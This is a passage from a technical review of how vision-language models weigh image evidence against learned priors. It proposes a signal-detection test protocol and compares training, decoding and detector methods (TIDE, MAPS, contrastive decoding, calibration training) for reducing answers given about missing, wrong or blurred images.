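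If a model answers every question, the formulas fail, so *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates. The criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. In *Represented but misread*, changing the stated base rate mainly moved the criterion, but it also changed d′ reliably in 28 of 72 comparisons. Researchers should therefore test several prompts before describing a model as cautious or undiscerning.

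### A proposed test protocol

These parts could be combined into one small test. The following protocol is a proposal, not an established procedure, and it requires token probabilities:

1. Write questions with two possible answers and ask them without images, separately for each model. Choose equal numbers for which the image contradicts the model's preference, agrees with it, or meets no clear preference.
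2. Ask the same questions, in the same words, with a clear image, the image at five levels of damage, and a blank one. Apply the damage at the model's input size, and make the worst level bad enough to bring accuracy on the no-preference questions down to chance.
3. At each level, use the accuracy *a* on the no-preference questions to estimate how much the image deserves to count, which is ln(a / (1 − a)). Compare this with how far the image shifts the log-odds on the other questions.
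4. Add wrong images from the same field, and offer a "cannot tell" option in two wordings. Calculate d′ and c separately for blank and wrong images.
5. Set aside a third of the questions and one kind of damage. Predict the model's errors on them from the change in log-odds when the image is removed, then add the estimates of reliability and weight and see whether the predictions improve.

In the third step, an accuracy of 95% would justify a shift of about 2.9 nats in the log-odds, and an accuracy of 60% would justify a shift of about 0.4. A model that shifts by 2.9 in both cases gives a badly damaged image as much weight as a clear one. These values are approximate because images with the same damage differ in how much evidence they retain.

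The fifth step tests whether precision is worth measuring. Suppose two images each shift the log-odds by 1.5, one because the model gives a clear image half its proper weight, and the other because a blurred image contains only that much evidence. Removing either image changes the log-odds by the same amount, but the estimates of reliability and weight predict that a sharper image would help only in the second case. If adding these estimates improves predictions of neither the model's errors nor when a sharper image corrects them, measuring precision adds nothing to plain image ablation.

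## Training models to respond to missing or weak evidence

A model that calls a banana yellow when the photograph clearly shows a green one gives the image too little weight. Giving the image more weight cannot fix a model that describes a banana when the photograph is missing, because there is no evidence to weight. Some methods therefore increase the image's influence on the answer, while others teach the model when to decline. The idea of precision implies that the image should gain influence only where it is reliable, and that the model should decline gradually more often as the evidence weakens.

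### Raising the weight on the image

One of the older methods needs no training. Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues published in 2024, runs a model on the image and on a distorted copy, then exaggerates the difference:

new log-odds = (1 + α) × log-odds with the image − α × log-odds with the distorted copy

If the distortion destroys all the evidence, the run on the distorted copy reflects only the prior, and the formula simplifies:

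new log-odds = prior + (1 + α) × image evidence

Contrastive decoding then acts as an integration weight of 1 + α on the evidence the model took from the image. In the earlier example, an observer who gave a sharp photograph of a green banana half its proper weight called the banana yellow. Setting α to 1 doubles the photograph's contribution from −1.5 to −3.0, which makes green the answer, with a probability of 69%. But a moderately blurred photograph also contributes −1.5 for a calibrated observer, who is right to favour yellow. The same setting would make that observer 69% sure of green, because a fixed correction amplifies weak evidence as much as underweighted evidence.

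The benefit is small on Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent model. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues compared several methods on it, using their questions about rare but real scenes. The table shows the model's prior adherence rate, its accuracy on questions it could not answer without the image, and its MMMU-Pro score as a check on general ability.

| Method | Kept its wrong text-only answer | Accuracy | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
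| None | 43% | 51% | 56% |
| Reasoning step by step | 48% | 43% | – |
| Instruction to focus on the image | 41% | 53% | – |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 39% | 55% | – |
| Training with a penalty on text-only answers | 32% | 62% | 42% |
| MAPS training | 35% | 59% | 57% |

Contrastive decoding makes a model less likely to give answers it would also give to an empty image. It works best when the image conflicts with what the model expects, but it lowers the model's MMMU-Pro score by 14 points, presumably because most of what a model expects is true and useful. It is still among the better methods that don't change the model's weights, but training helps more.

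Ma, Zhuang and colleagues' own method, MAPS, starts by finding the expectations that a model holds with more than 90% confidence. For each one, another model writes 20 sentences about real exceptions, and the original model trains on these sentences without any images. The aim is to weaken the prior. After training, seeing the image raised the log-odds of the correct answer by an average of 18.8 nats, up from 10.6 before. A weaker prior alone does not seem to explain this increase, because it would raise the log-odds equally with and without the image. The number of questions answered correctly without an image also barely changed (147 before, 154 after, out of 4,500). Either the text somehow increased the influence of images, or the training made the model's probabilities more extreme.

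### Examples in the prompt

Examples in the prompt can also teach a model to rely on the image. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models up to 32 pictures with correct answers before asking about a new one. A typical test picture shows a peacock with three legs, which models often say has two. The examples might be a five-legged dog and an ordinary parrot, each labeled with the number of legs visible.

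With 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL became 27 percentage points more accurate on pictures that contradicted its priors, but only 3 points more accurate on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the model how to format its answers, accuracy should have improved on both kinds of picture. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15 points on the unusual pictures and lost 2 on the ordinary ones. Models with 4 or 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less specific to unusual pictures.

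The large gains suggest that the models could already read most of these pictures, which fits the probes that found the colour of a blue banana in the activations. The gains don't show that the examples raised the weight on the image, because the examples could also have weakened the prior. Half of them were unusual where possible, and an observer who sees that unusual animals are common in this test should weaken its prior. Asking the question after the same examples but without the new picture would show how far the prior had moved.

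Counting legs was the hardest of the five tasks, and the only one in which both large models became clearly worse on ordinary pictures, by 6 to 7 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this decline to unreliable counting. The precision account predicts such a decline because, when a model often miscounts, its expectation that dogs have four legs corrects many of its errors. If the model stops relying on that expectation, it loses those corrections.

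### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues designed a training method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), to prevent mirages. They based it on two propositions, that ordinary training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image and that it never covers missing or wrong images.

The first stage teaches the model which picture belongs to which question. Each question comes with five candidates: the correct picture, a wrong one from the same field, a wrong one from another field, and two that belong to other questions. The model converts the question and each picture into vectors, and s is the cosine similarity between them. Training adjusts only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, to reduce this loss:

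loss = −ln [exp(s for the correct picture / 0.2) / sum of exp(s / 0.2) over all five pictures]

If all five similarities are equal, the loss is ln 5, or 1.61. If the correct picture has a similarity of 0.8 and the others 0.4, the loss falls to 0.43.

The second stage uses 3,000 questions, each with four pictures. The model learns to answer correctly when it has the valid picture. When the picture is black, it learns to reply that it can't answer because the picture is blank. When the picture is a wrong one, from the same field or another, it learns to reply that the picture doesn't show what the question is about. This stage trains a small set of weights added to the language model.

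Ahmed and colleagues applied this recipe to ten open-weight models, repeating some with different random seeds, for 15 training runs in total. On 1,000 new questions, the share of black and wrong pictures that led to a mirage fell in every run. It ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. These rates come from an automatic judge and are probably somewhat too high. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the judge's rate fell from 45% to 14%, while the rate estimated from a sample that people labelled fell from 39% to 12%.

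The averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the remaining errors are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on black pictures | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on wrong pictures from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on wrong pictures from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Valid pictures declined (false abstention) | 2.6% | 14.8% |

In all 15 runs, mirages remained most common with wrong pictures from the same field. To reject one chest X-ray and accept another, a model has to check the details the question mentions, whereas it can reject a black frame without reading the question.

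False abstention varied widely between runs of the same model, ranging from 3.5% to 25% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most valid pictures. The most extreme run, of InternVL3-8B, produced mirages on only 2.9% of unsuitable pictures but declined 44% of valid ones.

Much of this variation comes from differences in criterion, or how readily the models decline to answer. Both replies that decline begin with the same token, so Ahmed and colleagues could make a trained model less cautious by subtracting a constant from that token's score. In one Qwen run, this reduced false abstention from 29% to 10% but raised mirages from 6% to 10%. Two of the runs differed by 8 percentage points in mirages before the adjustment, but by less than 3 after the researchers matched their false abstention rates.

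The training also seems to have improved sensitivity. Applying the signal-detection formulas to the published rates for same-field pictures gives a d′ of 0.5 before the second stage and 1.7 after it, while the criterion rises from −1.1 to 0.1. The true gain is probably smaller, because the judge used for these rates often gave the original model no credit for correctly describing the wrong picture. Under the judge that did give credit, same-field mirages fell from 37% to 17%, but false abstention rose from 2% to 22%.

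### Which part of the training works

The contrast between pictures does not remove mirages. After the first stage alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages on 73% of the unsuitable pictures, up from 45% before any training. Adding the first stage to the second made no clear difference to mirages, but Ahmed and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

They do have a theorem in favour of a contrast, but it concerns a different one. It compares pictures by their *evidence advantage*:

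advantage = log P(correct answer | question, picture) − log P(correct answer | question, no picture)

A model that ignores pictures gives every candidate the same advantage. According to the theorem, such a model cannot minimise the combination of this contrast and the ordinary loss if pictures carry some information about the answers. The theorem does not cover the first stage of TIDE, which does not use answers.

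In a preliminary study, the researchers also trained the contrast that the theorem does cover. On a sample of training questions, the average advantage of the correct picture rose from 5.0 to 12.1 nats. Mirages on the test questions barely fell, from 76% to 72%, according to a judge that saw only the responses. This is expected from the log-odds sum, because making a picture count for more does not affect what happens without one. In the formula, the no-picture term is identical for every candidate and cancels out of the comparison, so the training never acts on it.

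To find out what makes the second stage work, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples:

| Training examples | Mirages, black | Mirages, same field | Mirages, other field | Valid pictures declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Valid pictures only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Valid and black | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong picture | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
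| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| Valid pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0% |
| Valid, black and randomly chosen wrong pictures | 0% | 16% | 1% | 24% |

Training on valid pictures alone made the model answer almost every question. Adapting a VLM to a new field with an ordinary set of questions and answers may therefore remove what little tendency it had to withhold an answer. What the model learned from training on black pictures applied only to black pictures.

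Training the model on questions that no picture could answer, such as who took the picture, tested whether practice at refusing is enough. The model learned to decline these questions but still produced mirages on 77% of unsuitable pictures overall. It also needs examples in which the picture is the reason for declining. For these examples, randomly chosen wrong pictures worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

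Ahmed and colleagues looked for situations that training leaves out and added them, which did not require the idea of precision. Training on black pictures taught the model nothing about wrong ones, and this also counts against a single learned estimate of how much the picture supports an answer. A model with such an estimate should have declined at least some of the wrong pictures too.

The effect extends beyond the training material. When the researchers left one of the ten fields out of the second stage, the trained model produced almost as few mirages on that field as a model trained on all of them (9.0% compared with 8.5%, averaged over the fields). The trained model was also less sensitive to the prompt. Telling the models to answer directly, with only a letter for multiple-choice questions, doubled the original model's mirage rate from 45% to 90% but raised the trained model's only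 from 14% to 16%.

### Detectors and instructions as alternatives

A separate detector can reject unsuitable pictures without any change to the VLM. Ahmed and colleagues tested eight such detectors, including one that uses SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, to measure how well the picture matches the question, and one that applies a linear probe to the VLM's activations. They set each detector's threshold on separate questions, aiming for the same false abstention rate as a TIDE model. The figures are again for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

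| Method | Mirages | Valid pictures declined | Correct answers on valid pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 2% | 55% |
| TIDE, both stages | 6% | 29% | 45% |
| TIDE, second stage only | 6% | 22% | 52% |
| SigLIP detector | 6% | 26% | 38% |
| Probe on activations | 5% | 38% | 40% |
| Instruction to decline if unsure of the picture's support | 7% | 38% | 41% |
| Asking first whether the picture supports the question | 1% | 71% | 24% |

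On this model, the SigLIP detector prevents as many mirages as TIDE training does. But the trained model answers more of the valid questions correctly, because TIDE also trains it to answer questions, whereas a detector can only discard answers.

The unmodified model handles any unsuitable picture that a detector misses, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the lowest mirage rate of the ten models before training, is a favourable case for detectors. At matched rates of false abstention, the full TIDE recipe produced clearly fewer mirages than the SigLIP detector in nine of the 13 runs that allowed a comparison, and the detector produced fewer in one.

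Instructions can make the original model much more careful. Asking it first whether the picture supports the question almost eliminates mirages, but the model then declines 71% of the questions it should answer.

### Declining more as the picture blurs

One of Ahmed and colleagues' smaller tests bears most directly on precision. They blurred valid pictures and recorded how often the models declined to answer. Neither stage of training had included blurred pictures. The table compares the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the version trained only on the second stage. The accuracy on answered questions is not in the paper but can be calculated from the published rates.

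| Blur (σ) | Original: declined | Original: accuracy when answering | Trained: declined | Trained: accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 22% | 65% |
| 2 | 9% | 47% | 27% | 64% |
| 4 | 13% | 42% | 44% | 64% |
| 8 | 27% | 32% | 75% | 59% |

The trained model declines more often as the evidence weakens, and the answers it still gives remain almost as accurate as before. An observer that tracked the reliability of its input would behave this way. The original model also declines more under heavy blur, but far too rarely to maintain its accuracy. Because the trained model declines more often, it answers only 15% of all questions correctly under the heaviest blur, compared with 23% for the original. The version with both stages was less selective, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 62% to 46%.

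A simpler explanation is that the model declines whatever resembles the examples it learned to decline, without estimating how much useful information the picture still contains. Blurring removes edges and texture, which makes a photograph more like the featureless black frames in those examples. It also makes the picture a poorer match for the question, as a wrong picture would be. The model would therefore decline more as blur increases. Its accuracy could hold up too, because a photograph of one large object survives blurring better than a page of small print and also looks less like a blank. The researchers found a similar rise in declining when they covered the middle of the picture, which fits both explanations.

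Two changes to the test would distinguish a model that tracks the reliability of evidence from one that responds to an image's resemblance to a blank frame. The first is to ask different questions about the same blurred photograph. A model that tracks reliability should still say whether a street scene shows day or night but decline to read a number plate, even though the photograph resembles a blank frame equally for both questions. The second is to dim a picture until it looks nearly black but everything in it is still legible. The picture would then look more like a blank frame, with little loss of evidence.

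Without such training, models can become more likely to answer when an image is damaged. In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues asked five models 1,000 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. Adding random noise to the images lowered every model's refusal rate, by 1 to 8 percentage points depending on the model and the type of noise. Reducing contrast had mixed effects.

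### Honesty training on questions that pictures cannot settle

MoHoBench contains about 12,000 questions that can't be answered from the picture alone. Some need outside knowledge, some assume something false about the picture, some are matters of opinion, and some are too vague. On average, the 28 models tested refused to answer 21% of them. The set is unusually hard because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer.

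They then trained three small models to prefer honest refusals, using four standard methods. Refusal rates, which had been between 13% and 29%, rose to between 83% and nearly 100%. To limit excessive refusal, they mixed in an equal amount of other training data. Accuracy on the academic benchmark MMMU fell by no more than about 3 points.

MMMU is a weak check on false abstention because its questions are very different from the everyday ones the models had learned to refuse. A better check would include both answerable and unanswerable questions about the same photographs. In some cases, training also made the models worse at explaining their refusals. After the simplest method, which trains a model to imitate example responses, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused more readily, but the score for its explanations fell from 7.0 out of 10 to 3.1.

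These models were trained on intact pictures paired with unanswerable questions. Ahmed and colleagues used similar training in a control experiment, and their model still had a mirage rate of 77%. Honesty training of this kind may therefore do little when a picture is missing or wrong.

### Training stated confidence

Because the precision of evidence varies by degree, a model could keep answering and state a confidence that follows it, rather than only choosing whether to answer or decline. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to state two confidences, one in what they saw and one in their reasoning, and combines them so that the lower one has more influence. For example, a visual confidence of 0.2 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 give a total of 0.33.

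The researchers reward the model when this total matches whether the answer is correct. They have no labels for whether the model saw correctly, so they derive a target for visual confidence from two measurements. They hide 80% of the image and calculate how much the probabilities of the words in the model's description change, and they calculate how uncertain the model was about each word:

visual certainty = log(change caused by hiding the image) − log(uncertainty about the words)

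The target is high when the description depends on the image and the model had little doubt about the description. The method combines image ablation with an uncertainty estimate, and in that respect it is the closest of these methods to precision weighting.

On Qwen3-VL-4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.42 to 0.10. The model's average confidence on mathematics problems with missing images also fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while on the intact problems it fell only from 0.93 to 0.83. Training never required the model to answer without an image, so the effect transferred from ordinary pictures to missing ones.

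It is less clear what the model bases its confidence on. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, replaced the model's written description of an image with a substantially different one and measured its confidence again. In 82 to 90% of cases the stated confidence hardly changed, compared with about 40% before the calibration training. When they hid everything the model had written, its confidence went up. They argue that a model could look well calibrated just by learning how often it succeeds on each kind of question.

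This objection is serious for precision, but incomplete. The image stayed the same throughout these tests, so the model might have judged the image's reliability directly, without using the description. But the model should be less confident in an answer based on a wrong description, however clear the image is, and it mostly failed to lower its confidence.

### Training on graded damage

A more direct test would train a model on the same questions at many levels of image damage and reward calibrated confidence. If p is the probability that an answer is correct and c is the stated confidence, the usual squared penalty has an expected value of:

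p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

This is smallest when c equals p. If a given level of blur lowers accuracy to 60%, the model does best by stating 60%, so training rewards it for estimating how reliable each picture is, without labels for the damage.

The important measurements would be made after training, on a kind of damage the model had never been shown. A model trained on blur and noise might have learned only what blur and noise look like. If it had learned to estimate reliability, its confidence should also fall correctly in fog, and stay high for a damaged picture that still answers the question. As the picture gets worse, it should have less influence on the log-odds, and the answer should return to the prior without becoming more certain than the prior justifies. Comparing the model with a TIDE model trained for the same time would show whether graded damage adds anything to black and wrong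 pictures.

Parts of this experiment have been done. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models on pairs of clean and damaged pictures, with eight kinds of damage at five severities. But training and evaluation use the same eight kinds, so a model could succeed because it is familiar with the damage rather than because it can estimate how reliable a picture is. Yang and colleagues also describe work by Du and colleagues, who use reinforcement learning on original and noisy versions of the same image to make a model's confidence respond to damage.

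*CLEAR* (2026) also trains on damaged pictures, but to keep accuracy high. The training reduced the accuracy gap between clean and badly damaged pictures from 7.3 to 5.3 percentage points. This helps a model extract more evidence from a poor picture, but doesn't teach it to notice when little evidence is left.

*An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (2026) comes closest to learning a precision weight, though in a smaller system. It freezes a network that combines several sources, such as images and text about films, corrupts some of the sources by random amounts, and trains only a small selector that sets how much each source counts. Any improvement must therefore come from the weighting rather than from better perception. Training a whole VLM does not separate the two. The system classifies inputs rather than answering questions, so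 it has no strong expectations from language to overcome.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a VLM's confidence stays calibrated under graded damage of an unfamiliar kind. The best evidence that training can produce something like sensitivity to precision is still the blur test, which used one model and 500 questions.
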